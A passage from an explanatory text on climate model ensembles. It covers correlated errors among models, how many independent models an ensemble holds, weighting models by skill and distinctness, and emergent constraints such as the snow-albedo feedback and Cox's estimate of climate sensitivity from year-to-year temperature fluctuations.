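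The maps of the models' errors show why. When Knutti and colleagues correlated them pair by pair, most of the correlations were positive, and some reached 0.9 for two models from one institution or two resolutions of one model. With an average correlation of ρ between the errors, and σ now the whole error of a single model, the error of the mean is

σ√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N]

which levels off at σ√ρ. (In the worked example σ is 0.5 K and ρ is 0.36, which gives the floor of 0.30 K again.) By this formula, the figures for CMIP3 imply an average correlation of somewhere between 0.25 and 0.4. Truth plus error predicts zero, so it fails. One distribution predicts 0.5, which is nearer but too high. For present-day temperature, the real climate seems to lie rather closer to the middle of the ensemble than a typical model does.

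Some of the error the models share could come from the observations. If ERA40 is too cold somewhere, every model looks too warm there. Knutti and colleagues consider this a minor problem for temperature, where the models' errors are much larger than the errors in the data, but a serious one for rainfall and radiation.

For many variables, the average of the models matches the present climate better than any single model does. This seems to favour truth plus error, but it is not evidence that U is small. People often explain it by saying that the models' errors cancel, but Rougier, writing on ensemble averaging, shows that the biases need not offset each other. At each point on the map, a single model's expected squared error is Var(U) + Var(R), while the mean's is Var(U) + Var(R)/N. Chance differences average out over thousands of points, so if the models are of similar quality, the mean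 will have a smaller overall error than any of them, even when U is large.

The mean can also mislead because it is not itself a possible climate. Nearly every CMIP3 model dries some land areas by more than 15% for each degree of global warming, but the strongest drying occurs in slightly different places in different models, so the average map contains no drying that severe. Knutti and colleagues found that rainfall changes in individual models span a range about 50% wider than those in the average map. Someone who reads the models as possible futures should therefore expect severe drying somewhere, even though the average map shows none.

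### Rank histograms

The one-distribution reading has its own test, which forecasters developed for weather ensembles. They call a forecast reliable if events it gives a p% chance happen p% of the time. To test an ensemble of 17 models, researchers sort the models' values for a quantity at one place, such as the average January temperature, from lowest to highest. The 17 values leave 18 slots, counting those below the lowest and above the highest. If the real climate is one more draw from the same distribution, the observation is equally likely to land in any slot.

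One place gives only one result, so researchers repeat the exercise across the map and count how often the observation lands in each slot. They plot the counts as a rank histogram, which is flat if the ensemble is reliable. Even in a reliable ensemble of 17 models, the observation should fall outside the models' range in two cases out of 18, or 11% of the time. If observations land in the outermost slots much more often than that, the ensemble is too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle slots, it is too wide. A slope from one side to the other means that the models are mostly too warm or mostly too cold.

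Annan and Hargreaves ran this test on CMIP3. In a blog post about their work, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), Annan says only that the ranges from treating models and reality as interchangeable are "not completely horrible", unlike the range from the truth-centred reading. That fits the error correlations, which also indicate that the real climate lies inside the ensemble but not at its exact centre.

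However, a flat histogram is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring points on the map share weather and model errors, so a thousand points amount to far fewer than a thousand tests. Opposite biases can also cancel out. If the models are too warm over half the map and too cold over the other half, the observations pile up in the lower slots in the first half and the upper slots in the second, and the combined histogram can look flat although the ensemble is reliable in neither. Abramowitz and colleagues describe the opposite misreading, in which regional biases make an ensemble look too narrow, and they regard such tests as necessary but not sufficient. Most modellers had also seen the observations of the present climate, or closely related ones, while building and tuning their models.

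### From the present climate to the future one

One can still make a reasonable case for keeping the 82%. Nobody designed the ensemble as a sample, but its spread has matched the observed climate tolerably well for some quantities, and a method that works doesn't need a tidy justification. This argument seems about right for present average surface temperature.

Tuning makes the models agree more closely on the present climate, but not necessarily on the future one. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two models can behave alike in the present climate and still have very different climate sensitivities.

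Knutti and colleagues found that, across the CMIP3 models, the size of a model's present-day temperature errors barely correlated with its projected global warming, its TCR or its ECS. At individual points on land, the correlation between present temperature and future warming rarely exceeded 0.4, so at most points present temperature explained less than 20% of the spread in the projections, and much of that could be chance. Newer models reproduced the current climate clearly better than older ones, but the spread of their climate sensitivities did not narrow significantly. The standard deviation was 0.78 K in CMIP1, 0.92 K in CMIP2 and 0.69 K in CMIP3. If present-day errors are so weakly related to future warming, the fact that an ensemble has the right spread for the present climate is weak evidence that its spread is right for future warming.

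A shared error can also grow with the warming. For example, every model might lack a process that hardly matters today but weakens the ocean's uptake of heat in a warmer world. Reality could then look like a draw from the same distribution as the models in 2000 but not in 2080. If the typical distance between reality and the centre of the ensemble grows to twice the models' standard deviation, a range that contains 90% of the models will contain the real climate only 59% of the time. A rank histogram of the present climate could not reveal this in advance. Past changes are a better test for such an error than averages are, and the sea surface trends at or beyond the edge of the CMIP6 range are a warning sign.

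For a projection, then, somebody has to supply Var(U). When Rougier and colleagues applied their framework to average December to February temperatures in 1980–1999, they took Var(R) mainly from the spread of the models and Var(U) from judgements about the models' quality at different latitudes. They could then check their predictions against the observations. The same judgement about 2080 can't be checked this way. Leaving U out is also a judgement, because it sets Var(U) to zero if the user relies on the standard error of the mean, and to Var(R) if the user counts votes.

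## How many independent models are there?

Many of the more than 100 models in CMIP6 share code, formulas or whole components, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separately built models would be. If ten models with the same convection formula all project drying in a region, their results may amount to ten tests of that one formula. Climate scientists need a definition of independence to say how much weaker the evidence is, but Katzenberger and colleagues still found no generally accepted one in 2026.

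### Which kinds of agreement are suspect?

All climate models simulate the same planet, so good ones should resemble one another even if they are independent. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree wherever observations tightly constrain a process. For example, two models aren't considered dependent just because both use the standard equations of fluid motion. Agreement needs explaining only where observations leave modellers a choice, as with cloud formulas, and copying is one possible explanation.

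A shared component can contain both well-understood and uncertain physics. The McICA radiation scheme calculates how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere. Katzenberger and colleagues find it in three American models (CESM2, GFDL-CM4 and E3SM), Canada's CanESM5, Britain's HadGEM3 and Norway's NorESM2. Physicists understand well how gases absorb radiation, so it isn't a concern that six models calculate this in the same way. The arrangement of cloud inside a grid box is much less certain, and all six models would share any assumption about it that came with the scheme. The NEMO ocean model is also widely used, including in HadGEM3.

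Even for a single uncertain process, it is hard to tell from two models' results whether they represent it independently. The models can use completely different formulas for the process and still give the same answer if the rest of each model is insensitive to it.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, start from probability theory instead. Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Climate models fail this test in its plain form, since anyone who hears that one model has an ECS of 3 °C will expect the next to be somewhere near that too. The useful version is conditional independence. Given some background knowledge K, A and B are independent if

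P(A | B and K) = P(A | K)

Whether two models are independent then depends on K. Taking K to be the true climate gives the truth-plus-error reading, which the correlated errors in CMIP3 rule out. Annan and Hargreaves propose that K should be the ensemble itself. Suppose a researcher has the output of all the models with the names removed, and has to guess which one is Japan's MIROC. Without special knowledge, she gives every output the same probability. She then learns which output belongs to MRI, a model from a neighbouring Japanese institute with some common origins. The two models are dependent for her if she now favours outputs that look like MRI's, and independent if she still considers the remaining outputs equally probable.

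Researchers tested whether models from the same centre are dependent, using surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure from the control runs of 25 CMIP3 simulations. In nine pairs, both models came from the same centre. For each pair, they took one model as known, ranked the other 24 outputs by similarity to it, and gave each a probability of being its partner, in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The true partner typically received a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.04 from blind guessing, so models from one centre are dependent, but not overwhelmingly. In most pairs, the average of the whole ensemble predicted a model slightly better than its partner did. A point 40% of the way from the average to the partner did better than either, with an error about 10% smaller than the average's.

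Annan and Hargreaves accept an odd consequence of this definition, that "ignorance implies independence". A researcher who doesn't know that two models share code has no reason to change her guess. The definition also doesn't use the observed climate, so models can all have the same error and still count as independent. It is therefore suited to finding near-copies, but it cannot show whether the ensemble as a whole is wrong.

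### Tracing the code

The most direct way to look for copying is to trace each model's origins. In 2018 Julien Boé counted how many components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) pairs of models shared, and compared the counts with how similar the models' results were. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, sharing even one identical component made the results measurably more alike, globally and regionally, and no component mattered more than the others.

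Boé had to rely on version numbers to tell components apart. He treated two components as different if the main version number differed, so the land models CLM4 and CLM4.5 counted as the same. But centres don't number their versions consistently, and a small change in version number may reflect a large change in the code. This is hard to check because much of the code isn't public. Reporting requirements that CMIP6 introduced have since made the ancestry of models easier to trace.

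In 2023, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced model ancestry further back with a family tree of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They followed the code for atmospheric physics because, as Stanley explains in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (2023), clouds contribute most to the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. Stanley counts 12 main families in the tree, while a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research institute, counts 14. The number depends on where one divides the tree into families. For instance, the two largest families share a common ancestor, but Kuma's team treated them as separate because they had split in the 1980s.

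The three largest families supply about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. Whether this matters depends on how similar the models within each family are. The six CMIP6 models descended from the British Hadley Centre's atmosphere model have very similar cloud feedbacks and above-average climate sensitivities, but the models in the two largest families, which have 17 and 14 members, are spread widely and fairly evenly around the ensemble average. When Kuma's team weighted models by ancestry, so that a family's size alone did not increase its influence, the average sensitivity of CMIP6 fell by about 0.25 °C, while that of CMIP5 hardly changed.

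Tuning is the main reason related models can differ so much. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that fitting a borrowed component to the rest of a model can change its behaviour substantially. In an extreme case, the climate sensitivities of CESM2 and NorESM2-LM differ by 2.7 K even though their atmosphere components are similar. A family tree of models shows which ones could share an error, but finding out whether they do requires checking their output.

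### Grouping models by their output

Using only model output, Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, took control runs from several ensembles and measured how similar the models were in their patterns of surface temperature or rainfall across space and time. They then built a tree by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models first and gradually adds more distant ones. Models from one institution, successive versions of a model, and models with versions of the same atmospheric component tended to be close together in the tree. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman extended the tree to CMIP5 in 2013.

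The method recovered much of the models' ancestry without any information about their code. But similar models may not be related. Annan and Hargreaves found unusually similar temperature fields in a French model from CNRM and an American model from GFDL, which have no obvious connection. They would not discount either model for this, since separate groups may have reached the same answer because it is right.

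There is also no natural distance at which two models become independent. If two models each have a typical error of 2 °C relative to observed temperatures, the typical difference between them can be at most 4 °C. Models therefore have to get closer together as they improve, and a measure based only on distance would show this as growing dependence.

Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models that lie close together on a map of model similarity. The models look like near-copies, but if the observations fall between them, they look like good models with errors in opposite directions. The distance between two models also doesn't show whether they share code or happen to produce the same rainfall through separate mechanisms.

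### Counting with correlated errors

Measuring each model's departure from observations, and then correlating these errors between models, avoids some of this. Two accurate models no longer look dependent just for being accurate. It also leads to a single figure for the whole ensemble, the effective number of models. The previous section put the typical error of the mean at σ√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N], where ρ is the average correlation between errors. With n independent errors it would be σ/√n. Setting the two equal gives

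n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With no correlation, n equals N. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.36, as in the previous section's example, n is 2.6. However many models there are, n cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.8 in this case.

In 2008, Jun, Knutti and Nychka concluded from correlated errors that the CMIP3 models are not independent of one another. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (2010), Pennell and Reichler tried to estimate how many independent models there are. For each of 24 CMIP3 models, they mapped the errors in 35 quantities, from cloudiness to sea-surface salinity, using seasonal averages over 1979 to 1999. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

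They then removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models, in order to see what similarity remained. They counted the effective models in two ways. One uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the table of correlations between models, which show how the errors divide among distinct patterns:

n = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The value of n ranges from 1, when all the maps are identical and only one eigenvalue is non-zero, to 24, when the maps are all unrelated and the eigenvalues are equal. The other method takes pairs of distant places and calculates how strongly the errors at the two places correlate across the models. With 24 independent models, these correlations should scatter by a known amount, and a wider scatter means fewer effective models.

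Pennell and Reichler estimated the effective number of independent models in an ensemble of 24. For the northern hemisphere, the eigenvalue method gave 7.5 and their other method gave 9. Twelve models supplied about 75% of the information in all 24. Models from the same centre explain little of this overlap, since leaving out six models that had a close relative in the ensemble raised the effective number by less than 10%. When Pennell and Reichler did not remove the models' average error, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four.

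Some of the shortfall may come from the smoothness of the error maps rather than from similarities between the models. The estimated number of independent models was lower for smooth quantities, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, than for patchy ones such as rainfall. A smooth map has few separate features, so two unrelated error maps can resemble each other by chance. If every map had only 12 independent features, the eigenvalue formula would give about 8 even for 24 unrelated models. However, Pennell and Reichler tested both methods on artificial data and found them reliable, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

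The eigenvalue formula measures how varied the models' errors are, whereas the formula for the mean measures how accurate their average is. When all the correlations equal ρ, the eigenvalue formula reduces to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ²], which has ρ² where the formula for the mean has ρ. For 30 models and a correlation of 0.36, it gives 6.3, compared with 2.6 from the formula for the mean. Published "effective numbers" are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

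### Independent models with correlated errors

A bigger problem is that a correlation between errors need not come from any connection between the models. The one-distribution reading, in which Xⱼ = M + Rⱼ and Y = M + R₀, already implied a correlation of 0.5 between independent models. To see why, let every R have variance σ². The errors of models i and j are then

Xᵢ − Y = Rᵢ − R₀ and Xⱼ − Y = Rⱼ − R₀

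Their covariance is Var(R₀) = σ² and each has variance 2σ², so their correlation is σ²/2σ² = 0.5.

The correlation comes entirely from R₀, the real climate's departure from the centre of the distribution. If the real climate is on the warm side, most models will look too cold, even though their developers copied nothing from each other. An unusually warm run of years has the same effect.

Thirty perfectly independent models with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.9, and adding more models can't raise it above 2. For 24 such models, the eigenvalue formula gives 3.6, which is within the range of three to four that Pennell and Reichler found without removing the average error. Their result alone therefore doesn't show that modelers copied from one another. The average correlation for surface temperature in CMIP3, about 0.25 to 0.4, is below the 0.5 benchmark, so we can infer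 little from it about which modelers borrowed code from others.

The table applies the formula for the mean to four imaginary ensembles of 30 models. The middle column uses correlations between the models' errors, and the right-hand column uses correlations between their departures from the centre M, which nobody could observe exactly in practice. As before, each model typically departs from M by 0.4 K.

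| Ensemble of 30 models | Effective number from errors | Effective number from departures |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct, no shared error | 30 | 30 |
| All distinct, shared error of 0.3 K | 2.6 | 30 |
| Ten distinct models, three copies of each, shared error of 0.3 K | 2.4 | 10 |
| All distinct, reality from the same distribution | 1.9 | 30 |

Replacing 30 distinct models with three copies each of ten models lowers the number calculated from errors only slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4, because once the models share an error, that error dominates the calculation. The number calculated from departures falls clearly when models are copied, but a shared error doesn't change it. The middle column is therefore the one to use for judging how far off the average might be, and the right-hand column for judging how many separate attempts the ensemble contains.

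Pennell and Reichler removed the average error, which moved them from the middle column towards the right-hand one. Their figure of 7.5 to 9 models is best read as a measure of the variety left without the common error. Annan and Hargreaves show why it is a mistake to treat these models as independent estimates of the truth. Each of eight such estimates would be equally likely to be too high or too low, so the chance of all eight missing on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The CMIP3 range for ECS, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then have a probability of over 99% of containing the true value, and so would the models' range for any other quantity. Annan and Hargreaves find this much too confident for models that share so many limitations. Pennell and Reichler don't claim such confidence either, and warn that the ensemble may understate the uncertainty.

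Near-copies seem to do limited harm to an average, at least in an ensemble like CMIP3. Annan and Hargreaves calculate that if eight of 15 independent models each gained a near-copy and so effectively counted 1.4 times, the ensemble's effective size would fall only from 15 to 14.6. The risk is greater when a few families make up most of an ensemble and each has its own characteristic response, as the Hadley family does in CMIP6.

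### Sharing an ocean but not the clouds

Two models can be independent for one purpose and not for another. For example, two models might share an ocean component but use different cloud formulas, with λ values of 1.3 and 0.8 W/m² per degree. In the simple energy balance of the first section, ocean heat uptake doesn't affect the eventual warming. Their ECS values of 3.0 and 4.9 K therefore depend on two separate treatments of cloud, so they count as two models for estimating eventual warming.

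Suppose that the ocean component the two models share takes up 0.7 W/m² per degree of warming when the real figure is 0.5. The models' TCR values are 1.95 and 2.6 K, but with the correct uptake they would be 2.2 and 3.0 K. Both values are too low because of the shared ocean error, though they still differ from each other because the models represent clouds differently.

For this reason, Abramowitz and colleagues treat a model's dependence as specific to the application and to the other models in the ensemble. Results from CMIP3 support this view. Pennell and Reichler found between about three and about 15 effective models, depending on which single quantity they considered. Two versions of the GFDL model had clearly related errors in the northern hemisphere but quite different ones in the southern.

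These counts also describe the present climate, but most users of an ensemble want to know about the future climate. Annan and Hargreaves caution that other data could lead to different conclusions about which models are independent.

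## Does weighting the models by skill and distinctness improve the projection?

Most multi-model averages give every model the same weight, which climate scientists call model democracy, or "one model, one vote". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) point out in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that this assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of these assumptions is true. The models share code and errors, and they differ widely in how well they simulate the observed climate. Their range may be too wide because it includes plainly unrealistic models, or too narrow because every model lacks the same process, and nobody knows which applies to a given projection.

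Weighting all models equally can work badly, as Arctic sea ice shows. In September, when the ice is at its smallest, some CMIP3 and CMIP5 models simulate almost none today, while others simulate more in 2100 than observers see now. A model that has already lost its ice can't show how fast the real ice will disappear. Subtracting the model's present-day error doesn't solve this, because ice loss depends on the actual temperature and stops once the ice is gone.

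### The weighting formula

Knutti's team adapted a method that Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues had published in 2015. It reduces a model's weight if the model is far from the observations or close to other models. Let Dᵢ be the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ the distance between models i and j. Both are typical differences (root-mean-square differences) in quantities that the analyst chooses. The weight of model i is

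wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

where the sum runs over all the other models. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The numerator measures skill. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for a model at a distance of σ_D, and 0.02 at twice that distance. The denominator roughly counts how often the model appears in the ensemble. It is close to 1 for a model with no near neighbours, and each exact copy adds 1.

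If models A, B and C are equally skilled, but A and B are near-copies and C is far from both, the numerators of their weights are equal and the denominators are about 2, 2 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the two near-copies together count as much as C. If A and B project a warming of 4.5 K and C projects 3.0 K, the weighted average is 3.75 K, compared with 4.0 K under equal weights. If A and B are less alike, at a distance of σ_S, the weights are about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.41.

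The analyst chooses the two radii, σ_D and σ_S. A very large σ_D gives the models equal weight again, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models. A very small or very large σ_S removes the correction for similarity, because either no models count as similar or all of them do. Repeated runs of one model help the analyst set σ_S, because they are known copies that differ only through internal variability.

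For the Arctic, Knutti's team compared the models with observations of average September ice extent, its trend, the monthly temperature pattern and year-to-year temperature variability. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted models project a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a 5–95% range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice. Without weighting, the range is too wide to support any conclusion.

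### Testing the weights on a model's future

Narrower ranges are only useful if they are right. Researchers check them with the perfect-model test that Räisänen and Palmer used for equally weighted models, and recalculate the weights for each stand-in:

1. Remove one model from the ensemble, with all its runs, and treat it as the real climate.
2. Measure how far each remaining model is from this stand-in over the historical period, and calculate the weights from those distances.
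3. Use the weighted models to project the stand-in's future.
4. Compare both the weighted and the unweighted projection with what the stand-in simulates.
5. Repeat with every other model as the stand-in.

The test also helps to choose σ_D. Knutti and colleagues looked for the smallest value at which the weighted 5–95% range still contained the stand-in's future about 90% of the time, and settled on 0.37. A smaller value would have given better predictions of the stand-ins' average sea ice, but the ranges would have been too narrow.

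Near-copies make this test too easy, because a close relative of the stand-in may still be in the ensemble and will receive a high weight. When the team kept only one model per institution, σ_D rose to 0.57 and the projected ranges became about 20% wider.

Errors shared by all the models are harder to deal with. In the notation used earlier, a stand-in is M + R and the real climate is M + U, so testing the weights on stand-ins never samples the discrepancy U. Weights that pass the test can therefore still fail for the real climate.

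Suppose a weighted projection has a standard deviation of 0.3 K, and its 90% range contains 90% of the stand-ins. If all the models also share an error with a typical size of 0.3 K, the range will contain the real climate only about 76% of the time. Knutti's team rightly treats passing the test as a minimum requirement.

### What weighting did to the CMIP6 projections

*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 129 runs from 33 CMIP6 models. It judged skill by five maps for 1980 to 2014: the pattern and variability of both temperature and air pressure, and the temperature trend. It ignored a model's error in global average temperature because that error isn't correlated with projected warming.

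The trend is the most informative of the five maps, but also the noisiest. Trends differ about as much between runs of one model from different starting states as they do between different models, so weighting by trend partly favors models that matched the observations by chance. Brunner and colleagues compared several mixtures and chose one that gave half the weight to the trend and half to the other four maps.

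They then ran a perfect-model test with 27 CMIP5 models as the stand-ins, leaving out the CMIP6 models directly related to each one. A projection scored better if it was close to the outcome and not too spread out. Weighting improved the score by about 17% on average, but in about 15% of cases it made the score worse, by up to roughly 25%. In the worst case, the stand-in was the Japanese model MIROC-ESM. The weights based on its simulated past lowered the projected warming, but MIROC-ESM itself warms more than the unweighted average.

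The largest gains came from stand-ins far from the centre of the ensemble. The real climate is probably nearer the centre, partly because modellers tune their models to match observations, so the 17% may overstate the benefit for an actual projection.

With real observations, the weights produced these results. Warming is for 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, and the likely range is the central 66%.

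| Quantity | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Weighted likely range | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, very high emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C | 3.1–4.6 °C | −13% |
| Warming, low emissions | 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.7–1.4 °C | −24% |
| TCR | 2.0 °C | 1.9 °C | 1.6–2.2 °C | −38% |

Nearly all the change from weighting is at the upper end of the projected range, because the models that warm most received low weights. The highest-weighted model, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times its equal share, and the bottom three received less than a twentieth of theirs. Skill affected most models' weights more than distinctness did. The main exception was MIROC6, which is so unlike the others that the correction for similarity more than doubled its weight.

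### The price of wrong weights

Good weights improve a projection less than bad weights worsen it. Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) argued this using a simple statistical model in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*. To see why, suppose two models have independent errors, and the expected squared error is 1 for the better model and 2 for the worse. An equal average has an expected squared error of 0.75. The best possible weights, 2/3 for the better model and 1/3 for the worse, reduce it to 0.67. If the analyst gets the ranking wrong and swaps those weights, it rises to 1.00.

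The loss from reversing the weights is three times the gain from getting them right, so weighting this strongly improves the projection on average only if the analyst identifies the better model more than 75% of the time. Milder weights of 7/12 and 5/12 gain less, but they help on average if the analyst is right more than 62.5% of the time, which is a reason to weight gently when the ranking is doubtful. The risk of misranking the models is greatest where internal variability is high, because a good model can then look poor by chance.

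Seasonal forecasters can measure the effect of weighting because they have decades of past forecasts to check. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, describes a comparison of two forecasting systems over about 40 years. An equally weighted average of the two beat either system alone, and weights fitted to all 40 years improved it further, but weights fitted to fewer than 20 years made the forecasts worse than equal weights did. Climate scientists have far fewer than 20 past cases of century-long greenhouse warming to fit weights to.

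Two models are a severe case, though. Knutti and colleagues argue that if the chosen quantities are unrelated to the projection, the weights are effectively random, and random weights shouldn't change the average of a large ensemble much. The worked example of shared errors supports this, since the typical error of the mean was 0.31 K with 30 models and 0.35 K with five. Weights so uneven that 30 models count as five would therefore raise the error by 0.04 K. The increase is small because most of the error is shared, and no weighting removes it. Weighting can distort the range more than the mean, because a few heavily weighted models that happen to agree will make the range too narrow.

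### Choosing a subset

Many users want a short list of models rather than a set of weights, for instance because they can run a flood model on only five projections. According to a review by Abramowitz and colleagues, *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties* (Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2018) showed that if a subset is chosen on skill alone, by taking the models with the smallest errors, its average can perform worse than a random subset's.

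The average of the best models can be less accurate than the average of randomly chosen ones if the best models are close relatives. By the formula given earlier for the error of the mean, five random models with an error of 1.0 each and a correlation of 0.36 have an average with an error of 0.70. Five better models with an error of 0.9 each and a correlation of 0.7 have an average with an error of 0.78, because their errors are more alike and cancel less.

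Optimising a subset of models for one variable can also worsen its estimates of other variables and make the uncertainty range too narrow. Herger's later work on Australian rainfall found both problems, according to the summary in ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets*. The estimates and the range both improved when the researchers optimised for several variables separately and merged the results.

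### Weighting the average as a whole

A newer approach evaluates the weighted average instead of the individual models. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, compares the two approaches by starting with two equally skilled models and adding copies of the second. If skill alone sets each model's weight, every copy gets a full share, and with ten copies the first model's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/11. If the analyst instead chooses the weights whose average best matches the observations, the first model's weight stays near 1/2 however many copies there are, because a copy can't improve the match and the copies just share the second model's weight. This method needs no separate measure of similarity between models.

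However, Grusdt and colleagues find that this approach tends to narrow the uncertainty artificially, because it produces a range of possible averages, which vary less than the models themselves. The result also depends heavily on which weights the analyst considers plausible beforehand. When the team applied the method to the climate sensitivities of 38 CMIP6 models, one seemingly neutral starting assumption about the weights kept nearly all the averages close to the unweighted mean. The estimate could move towards the 3 °C that other evidence favours only when they used a broader assumption.

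### Does past skill predict the future?

All these methods assume that a model's fit to the past is related to its projection of the future, but for many quantities, including temperature in CMIP3, the relation is weak. Weigel cites four further studies that found only a weak relation between present performance and projections, and another that found models' skill persisted only slightly from one part of the past century to another. There are physical reasons to expect this. A formula that works well today may fail in a warmer climate, and a process that is minor now, such as a carbon-cycle feedback, may become important. Weigel concludes that equal weights may be safer for many applications.

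Brunner's 17% gain can be reconciled with this because half of the weights' influence came from the warming trend, which is a response to forcing and does correlate with future warming. Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, used only the 1970–2014 trend to judge the CMIP6 models, and their weights also did well in a perfect-model test. So the evidence for weighting is strongest for global temperature. It doesn't carry over to other projections, such as regional rainfall, unless someone finds an observable quantity with a similar link to the projected change. The search for emergent constraints has the same aim. Knutti and colleagues say that observations often don't usefully constrain projections, and that weighting the models equally may then be the safest option.

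The objection doesn't rule out two simpler corrections. One is to reduce the weight of near-copies, which doesn't require past skill to predict anything, because a second copy of a model adds almost no information about any future. The method can wrongly reduce a model's weight. When Brunner's team added a copy of a German model, MPI-ESM1-2-HR, the weight of the Japanese MRI-ESM2-0 also fell, although the two have no obvious connection. But such a mistake only moves some weight between models, while leaving the copies in gives extra weight to whichever centre submitted the most versions. The benefit may also be modest, since near-copies did little harm to the average in CMIP3.

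Excluding plainly unrealistic models requires only the weak assumption that a model must contain the thing whose change it projects. A model that simulates no summer ice today fails this test for Arctic sea ice, but may still be useful for tropical rainfall. A model that creates or destroys substantial amounts of energy or water is suspect for almost any purpose.

Ranking the remaining models more finely requires stronger evidence. Knutti and colleagues ask anyone who does this to publish the unweighted result alongside the weighted one and to repeat the calculation with other quantities, datasets and periods. If the answer changes much, the weighting is probably too aggressive.

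## Can an observation of today's climate narrow the range?

Weighting models by past skill helps only if some observable quantity is closely linked to the change that scientists want to project. Snow gives the clearest example. When the land warms, some of its snow melts, and the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and warms the land further. Climate models differ almost threefold in the strength of this snow-albedo feedback (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects). Nobody can observe today how strong it will be over a century of warming, but much the same thing happens every spring, when the northern continents warm and their snow retreats.

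In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu compared the two feedbacks across the CMIP3 models. Models with a strong feedback in spring also had a strong one under long-term warming, and the relation was nearly linear. Satellites can measure the spring feedback, so researchers can use this relation to estimate the long-term one. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) shows that the relation also appears in CMIP5 and CMIP6.

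Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint. It is "emergent" because the relation between the two quantities appears only when researchers compare many models.

### From a scatter plot to a range

Let x be the observable quantity and y the future change. Researchers plot one point for each of M models, fit the line y = a + bx, and read off y at the observed x. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out how to calculate the uncertainty. If s is the typical distance of the models from the line, the variance of the prediction is

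s² [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the models' average. The 1 in the brackets stands for the scatter of individual models around the line. The other two terms cover doubt about the line itself, which grows as the observation moves away from the models' average. An error of σₓ in the observation adds roughly b²σₓ².

How much the range can shrink depends mainly on the correlation r between the observed quantity x and the projected quantity y. With many models and an exact observation, the spread in y shrinks to √(1 − r²) times its original size. A correlation of 0.77 removes 36% of the spread, and one of 0.31 removes only 5%. Halving the spread requires a correlation of 0.87. Many published relations that pass a test of statistical significance would hardly narrow a projection.

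### Climate sensitivity from year-to-year fluctuations

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the most popular target for emergent constraints. In 2018 Peter Cox, Chris Huntingford and Mark Williamson proposed estimating it from small year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature. They derived the relation from a simple theory before looking for it in the models.

The theory treats the climate as a single box with heat capacity C:

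C dT/dt = Q − λT

This is the equation N = F − λT from the first section, with the imbalance N now heating the box. Q stands for the random push of the weather, with a typical size of σ_Q. The box then has temperature fluctuations of typical size σ_T, and each warm or cold spell fades over a time τ:

σ_T = σ_Q / √(2λC) and τ = C/λ

A planet with a small λ sheds little extra heat when it is warm, so its fluctuations are larger and last longer. Heat capacity complicates this, because a large C makes fluctuations smaller but also longer. Multiplying σ_T by √τ removes C:

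Ψ = σ_T √τ = σ_Q / (√2 λ)

Since ECS is F/λ, where F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide,

ECS = √2 (F/σ_Q) Ψ

If F and σ_Q are about the same in every model, ECS is proportional to Ψ. Researchers can calculate Ψ from a temperature record alone, because in this theory τ equals 1/(−ln α), where α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's. For example, if the fluctuations were 0.1 K and α were 0.55, Ψ would be 0.13.

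*Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tested this on 16 CMIP5 models. They used one model per centre to avoid counting near-copies, choosing the one closest to the observed temperature record if a centre had several. For 1880 to 2016, they subtracted a straight-line trend in a moving 55-year window and calculated Ψ from what remained. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77. The simple theory underestimates the slope of this relation, so they took the slope from the models.

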